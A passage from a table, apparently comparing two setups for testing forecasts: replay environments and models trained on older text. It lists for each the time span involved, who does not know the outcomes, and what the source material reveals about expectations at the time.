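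| Replay environments | Weeks or months | Models trained before the events, but often not human readers | News articles quote odds and expert opinion |
| Models trained on older text | The time since the text ends | The model, but not its developers or human readers | The text records what people expected at the time |
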